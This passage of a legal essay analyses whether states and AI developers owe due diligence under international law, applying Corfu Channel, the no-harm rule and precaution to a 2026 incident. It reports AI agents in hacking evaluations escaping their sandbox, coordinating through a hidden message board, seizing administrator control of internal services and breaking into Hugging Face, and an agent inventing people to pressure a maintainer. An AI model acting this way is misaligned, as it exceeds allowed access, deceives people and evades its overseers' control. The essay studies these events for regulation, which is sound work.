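Lawyers who want a binding duty in cyberspace therefore rely heavily on Corfu Channel, which has no physical limit. The same two lawyers had already set out the argument at length in an earlier article. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, reason roughly as follows:

1. In Corfu Channel the Court called a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory against other states' rights a general and well-recognised principle. It did not confine the duty to mines or to the sea.
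2. A general rule of international law applies to new technology unless states have made a special rule that displaces it.
3. States have made no such exception for computers. In United Nations reports they have repeatedly agreed that international law applies to how states use them.
4. Servers and the people who run them are on some state's territory, and an intrusion can violate another state's rights without breaking anything physical.
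5. So a state must take reasonable steps against such intrusions from its territory when it knows of them or should know.

The no-harm rule can also be read to cover damage done through computers. Relying on it has an advantage for the injured state, which need not show that anyone violated its rights. The Trail Smelter arbitrators wrote of "injurious acts" in general and drew on earlier cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners. On this reading, the rule extends beyond environmental law, which is just the area where courts have used it most.

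Kenny (2023) rejects the premise that Corfu Channel states a general rule. He argues that Albania's duty to warn came from a specific right Britain had in that case, the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships sail peacefully through a state's coastal waters. He adds that in 2007, when the Court ruled on Serbia's duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia, it expressly declined to lay down a general rule for other duties of prevention. He also disputes that such duties apply everywhere by default. The collapse of one country's banks can set off a global financial crisis, yet states have accepted only non-binding commitments to prevent it.

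The two sides are closer than Kenny's tone suggests. Both treat due diligence as a standard of care that has to attach to some other rule, and they disagree about whether the sentence in Corfu Channel is such a rule. The wording of the judgment favours Coco and de Souza Dias. The Court based Albania's duty on three principles and listed the duty concerning territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. It would have had little need to do so if the duty came only from the right of passage. Still, the case was about mines, and one sentence from 1949 is weak support for a duty covering computers worldwide.

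State practice is a more serious problem. Governments warn each other about intrusions and help to stop them, but Kenny found no reported case of a government doing so because it thought it had a legal duty of due diligence. Lawyers call belief in a legal duty opinio juris. Israel has argued for caution because in environmental law the state usually controls or oversees the harmful activity, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This argument is persuasive for anonymous hackers who rent a server for an afternoon, but much less so for a large AI developer, a known company that its government could license and inspect like a power plant.

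In 2015 and again in 2021, a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Both times the group listed this among the "voluntary, non-binding" norms, and the 2021 group included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. A parallel UN working group, open to every state, could not agree even on that, and its chair moved the point to a separate summary. Kenny concludes that states do not think they have such a duty.

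Defenders of the duty reply that a voluntary norm does not repeal a binding one. The 2021 experts wrote that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". Canada made the same point in 2022, although it was still studying whether a binding rule exists. This rebuts the claim that the UN wording disproves the duty, but evidence that the duty exists is still missing.

A further objection is that the victim is often a private company. The duty in Corfu Channel protects the rights of states, and an intrusion into a company's servers does not obviously violate any of them. Coco and de Souza Dias answer that a state's rights extend to its nationals, and cite arbitrations from the 1920s. An article on AI agents in Just Security, an online law journal, similarly describes a duty that "arguably" covers harm to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

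The objection is easier to answer for the no-harm rule, because the owners of the land that the Trail smelter damaged were mostly private too. It is stronger against the Corfu Channel duty. Coco and de Souza Dias concede that, according to some lawyers, merely copying or corrupting data often violates no right of the victim's state. If so, the duty would not apply to many intrusions into companies.

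Defenders also disagree about how serious harm must be before the duty applies. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential restatement by a group of experts (second edition, 2017), treats the duty as binding, but only where an operation has "serious adverse consequences" for another state. Coco and de Souza Dias point out that *Corfu Channel* contains no such threshold, and think the experts borrowed it from the no-harm rule. If so, they also raised the threshold, because the 2001 articles require only significant harm.

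### What governments accept

The CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects governments' statements on the question. The American and Chinese positions matter most for AI because those two countries host most of the leading developers. Neither country has clearly accepted a binding duty.

The United States wrote in 2021 that it had not identified the practice and opinio juris needed for a general obligation, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*. But it added that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". "Must" is surprisingly strong after that denial, and another government could cite it against the United States. That government would probably struggle to present it as a legal concession, because American diplomats have usually opposed making the UN norms binding, according to EU Cyber Direct,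 a European project on cyber diplomacy.

China's statement, also from 2021, is stricter in tone and says that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory, or computer facilities under its government's control, to be used for activities that undermine "national security or interests". The passage doesn't mention due diligence or customary law, and it sets no minimum level of harm. Almost anything could undermine a state's interests, including a foreign newspaper's website. The passage reads more like a claim about sovereignty than a promise to supervise Chinese companies.

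The United Kingdom denies that the duty is binding. In a 2021 statement, it reasoned that because states have called the norm non-binding, "there is not yet State practice sufficient to establish" a specific customary rule. France's defence ministry, by contrast, wrote in 2019 that states have "a customary obligation" to ensure that nobody, including private groups, uses their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. A state that fails to do so may face countermeasures, but France does not accept that this failure alone would justify the use of force.

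Costa Rica has taken the broadest position. It accepts both the Corfu Channel duty and a separate duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, and it believes the second covers non-physical harm, including harm done through computers. Its examples are online incitement to violence and disinformation campaigns. Many governments would worry that this reading gives their neighbours a say in what their citizens publish.

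The CCDCOE lists twelve states that treat the duty as binding, ten of them European, plus Australia and Japan. Austria, Denmark and Ireland have taken the same position. Israel denies that the duty is binding, and Argentina has expressed doubts. New Zealand was "not yet convinced" in 2020, but has since published a new position, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025). Those who accept the duty differ on what sets it off:

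| Position | Harm or conduct that triggers the duty | Does non-physical harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | An internationally wrongful act | Not stated |
| Netherlands (2019) | Violation of a right, with sufficiently serious consequences | Yes |
| Norway (2021) | Serious consequences for another state's right | Not stated |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Violation of a right or, separately, significant harm | Yes |
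| Denmark (2023) | Significant harm, beyond inconvenience or minor disruption | Not stated |
| African Union (2024) | An internationally wrongful act | Not stated |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Serious consequences for the target state | Yes |

Kenny described the duty's supporters as mostly European, which was fair when his article appeared in December 2023. The next month, the African Union adopted a common position on behalf of its 55 member states, declaring that every state has the Corfu Channel obligation and that the obligation applies in cyberspace. That makes it much harder to dismiss the duty as a European project. Kenny also observed that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not accept the duty. This is still true of the United States and the United Kingdom, but France is an exception.

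On this evidence, the view that states have a binding duty in cyberspace is credible and gaining support, but it is not settled law. A claim against the United States would be especially difficult. Even recent proposals to regulate AI through this duty tend to leave open whether it is binding. Luo (2026), for example, would use the duty to regulate companies that rent out computing power, but writes of states' obligations "where applicable".

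Norway's position may be the most useful for AI. Norway says the duty applies wherever hazardous activities create a risk of transboundary harm, "regardless of the nature of the activity". That could include a dangerous AI evaluation, even though it is neither a crime nor an attack. But Norway also denies any general obligation to prevent cyber operations, so it might accept a duty to stop an escaped agent without accepting a duty to check the sandbox beforehand.

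### Four cases against the threshold

Suppose Hugging Face had been a foreign company. It lost the secrecy of some private code. In *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, Ritti (2026) reported "public staging" of some of the downloaded material, which would make that loss worse. The company could also calculate its rebuilding costs. These harms to property and industry are more than detectable, so they probably count as significant.

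The *Tallinn Manual* requires serious consequences for the company's home state, which would be harder to show because the agents read little customer data and left the public models intact. The limit to physical consequences would also be an obstacle, so the victim's government would do best to rely on the customary no-harm rule and argue that the limit applies only under the 2001 articles.

The easiest case is an agent that shuts down a hospital network in another country, forcing ambulances to go elsewhere. Patients could die, so the harm would be physical even though it began with software, and human health is among the Commission's examples. The Czech Republic specifically mentions attacks with serious consequences for its healthcare facilities. Coco and de Souza Dias go further and regard the attacks on medical research and healthcare organisations during the COVID-19 pandemic as violations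 of states' rights whether or not they did material damage. A short failure of the appointments system would be different, and Denmark would probably call it a minor disruption.

Stolen model weights are a much harder case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy, and nothing has stopped working. But the thief may have acquired something very expensive to make, and a court could estimate the loss from training costs or lost sales. The claim is weak under Corfu Channel, for the reason that Coco and de Souza Dias concede about copied data. It is stronger under the no-harm rule, since Coco and Dias give the use of AI to extract private data as an example of what that rule covers. Limiting the rule to physical harm would exclude the theft of weights.

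When a model is stolen, the greater danger may be what the thief does next, such as removing its safeguards and using it to attack a power grid. That looks like the kind of unlikely disaster the Commission wanted to include, but it would depend on the thief's later choice, much as the use of stockpiled weapons depends on a decision to fight. A government could reasonably argue that the theft is covered and the later attack is not, although its neighbours would worry most about the attack.

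The threshold works worst when the harm is made up of many small losses. If an agent took €20 from each of a million people, spread evenly over fifty countries, the total would be €20 million, but each country would lose only €400,000. Within one country it makes sense to add the losses together, as the Trail Smelter arbitrators did when they made one award for damage to many properties. Adding them across borders is harder, because the Commission defined transboundary harm by reference to the territory of an affected state. Each of the fifty governments might therefore have to show significant harm on its own, and a large country would struggle to do so with a loss of €400,000.

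One could argue instead that the threshold should apply to the risk of the activity as a whole, since the International Law Commission combined probability and damage to decide which activities need precautions. That reading would suit software, which can harm people in many countries as easily as in one. It also fits the reason for tolerating small harms, which the Commission described as "mutual impacts" that states put up with because they also cause them. Most countries do not host a leading AI developer, so they would bear the small losses without imposing any in return.

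## What must be foreseen: knowledge, warning signs and precaution

A state does not break the no-harm rule by failing to prevent harm that nobody could have foreseen, because a duty to take care covers only dangers that someone knew about or could have discovered. The same would be true of developers if a legislature applied the rule to them. Responsibility therefore depends largely on what OpenAI and the other developers knew, or should have known, before their agents escaped.

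### Knowing and being expected to know

Actual knowledge means being aware of a fact. Someone has constructive knowledge of a fact if they didn't know it but should have, because a reasonable person in their position would have known. If only actual knowledge counted, people could escape liability by not investigating.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court inferred that Albania actually knew about the mines. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) use a more objective test, under which an activity carries a risk if a properly informed observer would have recognised it, even if the people in charge did not. Harm alone does not prove that anyone could have recognised the risk.

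It can still be hard to prove that someone should have known. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, after months of complaints to the police. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to life, and decided that they did not.

A duty to find out about risks goes further, because someone can break it by failing to investigate. In Tătar v. Romania (2009), a father and son lived near a gold mine that used cyanide. They could not prove that the mine had made the son's asthma worse, but the European Court of Human Rights still ruled against Romania because it had not properly assessed the risks or informed the public.

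The International Law Commission also wrote that the duty of prevention becomes more pressing as knowledge of a hazardous activity grows. This matters for AI because developers can record and search almost everything their agents do. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs. It found that during one training run for the research prototype, agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This evidence was in the company's own records, though by the time of the review OpenAI had improved its search methods and knew what to look for.

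### The kind of harm and the exact chain of events

Almost no one foresees an accident in detail, so courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. In the British case of Hughes v. Lord Advocate (1963), workers left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the workers should have expected that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and that was enough to establish liability.

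A year later, in Doughty v. Turner, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two afterwards and burned a worker. The employer won because the eruption was not foreseeable, even though a splash was. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and each depended on how broadly the judges described the harm.

In the Hugging Face case too, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. No one could have predicted that agents would find an unknown flaw in one internal service, pick up 14 exposed credentials and enter one company's servers. But safety researchers and policy analysts had been predicting for years that an AI system would get out of control and hurt somebody, as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) pointed out. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former member of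 OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" that developers had long expected such an incident.

For deciding who was careless, a better description than either of these is that agents in a hacking test would get around the limits on their internet access and use outsiders' credentials or systems to complete a task. A developer that foresees this knows that it should seal the sandbox, watch the runs and be ready to stop them. The narrow description would excuse almost every developer, because a capable agent will usually find a route that its developer had not thought of. The broad one would make nearly everything foreseeable without helping a developer decide what to do about it.

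Voss (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that research co-written by OpenAI and published in May 2026 had already shown agents straying beyond their assigned target. That makes the middle description easier to defend, though attacking the wrong part of a test is still quite different from attacking another company.

### What OpenAI's warnings established

Three groups at OpenAI had relevant knowledge before the evaluations resumed on 7 July:

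| Group | What it knew | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | Agents would get out again |
| On-call responders, 27 June | An ExploitGym run was using the board and moving through the internal network | The same, in the evaluation that later reached Hugging Face |
| Leaders of the response, 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Agents would attack other systems that stood in their way |

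The May team therefore had actual knowledge that the barrier to the internet had failed. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the team knew about the Hugging Face credentials. But OpenAI's own systems had logged an agent writing to a Hugging Face repository on 26 May, so the company could have found out. For the harm as described above, that is a good case for constructive knowledge.

The leaders in July were in a different position, because nobody seems to have told them what the message board meant. Their ignorance matters to whether they were personally to blame, but much less to whether the company was. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an American appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Otherwise a company could avoid knowing things by dividing up the work. That was a criminal case about reporting cash withdrawals, and other courts have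 been reluctant to go so far, especially where the offence requires intent. Leaders' ignorance is also a weak defence for a state. In Corfu Channel, the Court inferred what the Albanian government knew from what Albanian lookouts must have seen.

Engineers at a large AI company see odd behaviour every day, so it would be unrealistic to add up their observations and treat the whole company as having understood every one. Constructive knowledge is a better standard because it depends on whether a reasonable company would have had a way to pass on this particular warning. OpenAI explained that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now setting up a procedure for escalating signs of misbehaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents. This plausibly explains the gap, but someone handling agents that had broken out of a sandbox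 in May could have messaged the security team without a new procedure.

OpenAI's best defence is that on 5 and 6 July it closed the route the agents had used, and that they later got out through a separate flaw nobody had known about. Closing the route would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software fault, but it was a poor response to agents that look for faults. The July leaders knew enough to see this even without the message board.

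### Anthropic, AISI and the effect of 21 July

Anthropic's position before July was different, because it did not know that its test environment was connected to the internet. Anyone who knew about the connection could easily have foreseen the harm, since the company had told a model to break into a target. The case against Anthropic is therefore mostly that it had a duty to find out whether the sandbox could reach the internet, which is quick and easy to check.

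OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July made it harder for everyone else to claim that they had no warning. AISI could hardly make that claim, because its agents misbehaved at least four days later and one of the models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. AISI had also deliberately given the agents the internet access they used. One agent invented people to put pressure on a maintainer, trying to get malicious code into someone else's project. This is not very different from intrusion, though AISI might call it deception and so a different kind of harm. Four days is a short time for a government body to change its testing, although Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations within two days.

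Sabin reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The first question in any such case is whether the test ran before or after 21 July.

Other developers could still make some narrower claims after that date. One that tested its agents only on office work could say that OpenAI's disclosure concerned hacking tests with safeguards switched off. That argument became much weaker on 26 August, when OpenAI revealed that the trouble had begun with a spreadsheet. A developer with much less capable models could correctly say, until its models improved, that its agents were unable to find new flaws. Developers could also say that they did not expect agents in separate runs to organise themselves, at least until OpenAI described the message board at a security conference in August.

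The hosting state is less able to know any of this. Toner pointed out that no policy for managing the risks of frontier models would have required either company to alert the government. The United States may therefore have had no actual knowledge of OpenAI's problems until everyone else did. Alabama's attorney general has now subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Sabin. Since 21 July no hosting state can claim to be unaware that such tests are dangerous, but under the Corfu Channel formula it may still have a defence if it did not know that a particular test was going wrong on its territory.

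### The precautionary principle

Foreseeability works less well when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. An AI model disabling a power grid on its own, or permanently escaping human control, would be much worse than anything that happened in July, but neither has a known precedent.

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay in guarding against serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only "cost-effective measures".

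The weak form of the precautionary principle permits a state to act before the evidence is conclusive. For example, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has accepted that a government may in good faith base health rules on a respected minority opinion among scientists. The strong form requires the state to act. The most demanding version also reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry out an activity must first show that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this by saying that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. An AI developer could not meet that standard today, since no one fully understands what a new model might do.

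The principle's legal status is disputed. In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. In 2010 the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret a river treaty, but refused to reverse the burden of proof. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend towards" making precaution part of customary law. It also linked precaution to due diligence, and held that a state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The weak form is therefore fairly secure in environmental matters. The strong form has some support there, mainly through due diligence, and its use outside environmental and health law is uncertain.

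### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

The most developed attempt to apply the principle to AI comes from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
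2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers more than the environment.
3. For serious or irreversible threats, it requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. Precaution extends this to grave threats that remain uncertain.
5. A state owes this protection to people abroad if the threat comes from its territory.
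6. The benefits of AI do not justify delay.
7. So states must regulate the development of AI.

The argument includes the human rights step because a state worried about AI might struggle to find a court with the power to hear a claim based on precaution alone, whereas several human rights bodies already take complaints. Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, so the hosting state would have the duty to supervise its developers.

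The second premise claims too much. Most of the treaties that Druzin and colleagues cite concern the environment, and most of the others concern chemicals, biotechnology and food. Druzin and colleagues also rely on European Union courts, but precaution is a general principle of EU law, which does not bind the United States or China. They acknowledge in a footnote that at least one specialist confines the principle to the environment. The third premise is stronger if it rests on due diligence, because a state that ignores plausible signs of danger is not making an adequate effort.

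An evidence threshold of any probability above zero is far too low, because almost any technology would meet it. "Plausible indications" of harm is a more sensible test. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but that figure seems to come from a different survey. Such surveys show that qualified people are worried, which has some legal weight, but they provide little evidence of how the harm would happen.

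The events of 2026 are better evidence. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the Hugging Face attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The attack also partly showed why people might not be able to simply switch off a dangerous system. OpenAI did switch its models off, and nothing suggests that they resisted. But after reporting on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the prototype's model family, OpenAI found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. These events easily meet the test of plausible indications of serious harm to outsiders. The evidence for extinction is much more indirect, though probably enough for the weak form of the precautionary principle.

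The fourth premise has support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if no one dies. It also endorsed a precautionary approach, but in a passage about the environment and climate change.

The individual cases give less support to a duty to deal with potential threats than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite the European judgment in Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) as an example of this duty. Methane had exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. Turkey lost because it had ignored a known danger, so the judges did not need to rely on precaution. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders, in which the Committee considered sea-level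 rise 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life.

Whether the right to life covers people abroad is even less settled. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the cause lies within it, and the Human Rights Committee has taken a similar view. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal bring climate claims against 32 other countries. Of the two main hosting states, China has signed the treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it, and the United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state. That is correct, but it does not show that the customary right covers people abroad.

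This hardly matters for extinction, because a state that failed to prevent it would also fail its own population, but it matters a great deal for smaller disasters. If an American developer's AI agent shut down a hospital in Kenya, the patients' families would have to rely on the fifth premise, which the United States would dispute.

Critics of regulation attack the sixth premise most. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that by then it may be too late. They quote an ambassador for Vanuatu, who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also point out that Cass Sunstein, perhaps the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophic risks to which no one can assign a probability.

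This is a good reply to the claim that precaution never makes sense, but the benefits of AI must still be weighed. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, delaying it will also lead to deaths, so the right to life is a reason against delay as well as for it. Even the evaluations that went wrong were partly a precaution, since a developer that stops testing how well its models hack will not know what safeguards they need.

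The balance between AI's risks and benefits depends on the measure. Running an existing monitor on every dangerous evaluation would cost a developer little and would not delay new medicines, so even the weak form of the precautionary principle, together with due diligence, is enough to justify requiring it. Justifying a long halt to AI development would take the strong form and much better evidence that the danger outweighs the lives AI might save. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, and human rights bodies generally let each state choose how to meet its obligations. A government could therefore accept Druzin and colleagues' whole argument and still pass a fairly modest law.

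## Due diligence: how much care a state must take

How modest such a law could be depends on due diligence, the standard of care by which a court would judge a state's efforts to prevent harm. For a long time many lawyers thought the standard required very little. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, recalled that by the early 2000s some saw it as "soft law", because each state could adapt it so freely to its own circumstances. Ridings is studying the subject for the International Law Commission and thinks that view is out of date, mainly because of several recent advisory opinions from international courts. (Companies use the same phrase for the human rights checks they run on their own business, which a later section covers.)

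### A duty to try

An opinion on deep-sea mining explains the basic idea best. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsoring state must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) decided that "ensure" creates an obligation of conduct rather than a guarantee that the company will comply. The state has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

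The chamber thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction, since no government can supervise everybody. It also did not want a state to be free to ignore what its companies did abroad just because a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own. Under a duty of due diligence, the state is responsible for its own carelessness, and the company remains responsible for the damage.

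Under the Convention, a state sponsoring a mining company is also not liable for damage the company causes by breaking the rules, as long as the state had adopted laws and administrative measures that were reasonably appropriate for making the company comply. By analogy, if a state hosting an AI developer had sensible rules for dangerous evaluations and enforced them, it would not be in breach if an agent still escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, however much the victim lost.

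Maljean-Dubois (2021), in *The No-Harm Principle as the Foundation of International Climate Law*, argues that a breach of due diligence is fairly easy to prove, because the claimant only has to show which measures the state failed to take. Compensation is harder to get, because a court will also require a direct causal link between the missing measure and the damage.

The International Court of Justice set out the two parts of an adequate effort in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. A state must adopt appropriate rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private companies. In 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) was more specific, requiring legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, with enough vigilance to make them work.

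A state that passed a strict AI law but had only two inspectors for the whole country would therefore fail its duty of due diligence, because it would not be vigilant enough in enforcing the law. If OpenAI were held to the same standard as a state, it would have failed in the same way when it did not run its reasoning monitor on the evaluations that reached Hugging Face.

### When the standard becomes stringent

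The 2011 chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Precautions that are good enough now may not be once scientists know more, and riskier activities need more care. Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, and extracting them is riskier still, so a sponsoring state has to supervise extraction most closely. The supervision AI evaluations need also varies with risk. A test of how well a model summarises contracts needs little, a hacking test in a sealed sandbox needs more, and one with live internet access needs the most.

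The chamber also gave an example of the standard rising. The older mining regulations for one type of mineral required companies to use the best technology available to them, while newer regulations for another type required "best environmental practices". The chamber treated the newer wording as evidence of what diligence had come to mean and interpreted the older regulations accordingly. A government therefore can't assume that rules it wrote for last year's AI models are still adequate.

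In 2024 ITLOS applied the standard to greenhouse gases, which warm and acidify the sea. It called the standard "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm was high. But the necessary measures could vary with each state's means, according to an ITLOS press release. The International Court of Justice also called the standard "stringent" in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025. In the Court's view, science had "indisputably established" the risk, which was urgent and threatened every state. More generally, the Court held that states must take more care as harm becomes more probable and more serious.

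Ridings has pointed out that neither court explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. Cheigh (2024) had already made the same criticism of the ITLOS opinion in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. The International Court of Justice did add that climate change calls for "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention", but this does little to explain the difference between the two standards.

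The dangers of AI only partly resemble those of climate change. Since July 2026 it has been clear that agents in hacking tests may break into outsiders' systems, but the known damage has been limited and mostly repairable. A catastrophe caused by AI would be serious and irreversible, but experts disagree about how likely it is. A court that followed the climate opinions would probably not call the standard stringent for AI in general. It might not need to, because even an ordinary standard would require a state to supervise hacking tests once it knew how they could go wrong.

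### What raises or lowers the standard

The most convenient list of factors is in the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025): the probability and degree of the risk, scientific knowledge, available technology, international standards, and each state's capabilities. The Institute is a private association of scholars, so its resolution is not binding, and the resolution covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. But its list is very close to the one in the Court's climate opinion. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, adds the state's control over the source of the danger and the vulnerability of the people who might be hurt.

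**Probability and severity.** The Court's main addition here was to hold that the combined acts of many states and companies can create a risk of significant harm, even if no one can work out each state's share. In the earlier example of the pestered open-source maintainers, each hosting state would have to consider what its own developers were adding to the problem.

**Scientific knowledge.** A state must seek information about the risk, as far as its resources allow. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, told his colleagues on the International Law Commission that a state with greater technological capability should be expected to know more. A government with its own AI testing institute would therefore find it harder to claim it did not know of a risk than one without.

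**Available technology.** The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, though cost matters. Checking whether a sandbox is connected to the internet costs little, so a state that hosts hacking tests has little excuse for not requiring the check. Due diligence cannot require developers to guarantee that a capable agent will never try to get out of its sandbox, because no one yet knows how to do that.

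**Control.** Besson distinguishes a state's control over a company because of its nationality from its control over what happens on its territory. In the earlier example of the American company that runs its models in a Norwegian data centre, Norway can cut off the electricity but may not know what the company is testing. The United States can order the company to test differently, so it owes more care over how the company designs its evaluations. Norway's main duty would be to act quickly if someone reported an attack coming from the data centre.

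**Capacity.** The Court expects more from a state with greater means, because each state must use "all the means at its disposal". It added that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. For Besson, every state must meet a minimum standard, which judges have described as the conduct of a "good government". The duty also has an upper limit, because due diligence cannot place a disproportionate burden on a state.

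Besson also rejects the test in some older law, under which a state only had to protect foreigners as carefully as it protected itself. The Swiss court took much the same approach to the shooting range. Under the modern standard, a government that lets its developers put its own citizens' data at risk cannot defend itself by saying it treated its neighbours no worse.

### Two hosting states

Suppose that one wealthy state hosts four companies that train the most capable models. Another hosts a single laboratory with thirty employees, which adapts models that other people have published. Its government has a small police unit for computer crime but no AI experts. The factors would lead to something like this:

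| | State with four leading developers | State with one small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute that covers models in testing as well as those on sale, requires permission for hacking tests with safeguards off, and lets an official stop them | A ban on breaking into computers, and a duty to tell a named official before any dangerous test |
| Inspection | Permanent technical staff who arrive unannounced, check sandboxes and read logs while tests are running | An outside expert who checks the sandbox before the first dangerous test |
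| Enforcement | Someone on call at all hours who can halt a run, and fines that a very rich company would notice | The power to disconnect the laboratory's computers, and ordinary fines |

Both states would also have to make sure that someone assesses the risks beforehand and warns anyone in danger, as the next section explains.

The wealthy state's list is demanding because every factor calls for more care. Its developers' models can find unknown flaws, it can afford inspectors, and the basic precautions are cheap. Its inspectors would need to act quickly, since the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days. The UK AI Security Institute stopped all its runs within an hour of noticing odd traffic, which suggests that a fast response is realistic.

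Even this state would not have to watch every computer in the country. In 2021 the UN's group of government experts expected states to take feasible steps against wrongful activity by computer, but not to monitor everything on their territory, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026). Its inspectors could ignore an insurance company's chatbot and concentrate on the few dozen tests that might hurt someone.

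Suppose the small laboratory obtains a model nearly as capable as the best and strips out its safeguards. The risk rises sharply, but the government is no richer. The opinions give no formula for weighing the greater risk against the state's limited means. The 2011 chamber faced a similar problem, because mining companies from rich countries could seek sponsorship from poor ones in the hope of lighter controls. It held developing countries to the same basic obligations as other countries, so that companies would have less reason to look for a more lenient sponsor.

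The same answer makes sense for AI. A government that cannot inspect a dangerous test can still forbid it, which takes few resources. It could also ask another country's testing institute for help. Oyarzábal wants the International Law Commission to consider this kind of cooperation for states that cannot meet the standard on their own.

### The United States in June 2026

The United States is the closest real example of the wealthy state. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By its express terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on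 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) covers these events and fairly describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

Legally, this falls well short of the list. A state can choose its own means of preventing harm, so a voluntary scheme has some value. But in the climate opinion the Court said that a state's measures must regulate private operators and include effective monitoring and enforcement, and a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Export controls are binding but poorly suited to agents that break out of a test in the developer's own network.

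The biggest gap is in inspection. The framework lets the government examine models shortly before release, but OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a pre-release check might never have covered it. The government was policing which models customers could buy while the trouble was inside OpenAI's laboratory. OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet on 26 May, and when an internal alarm went off on 27 June, Anthropic's two models were still off the market.

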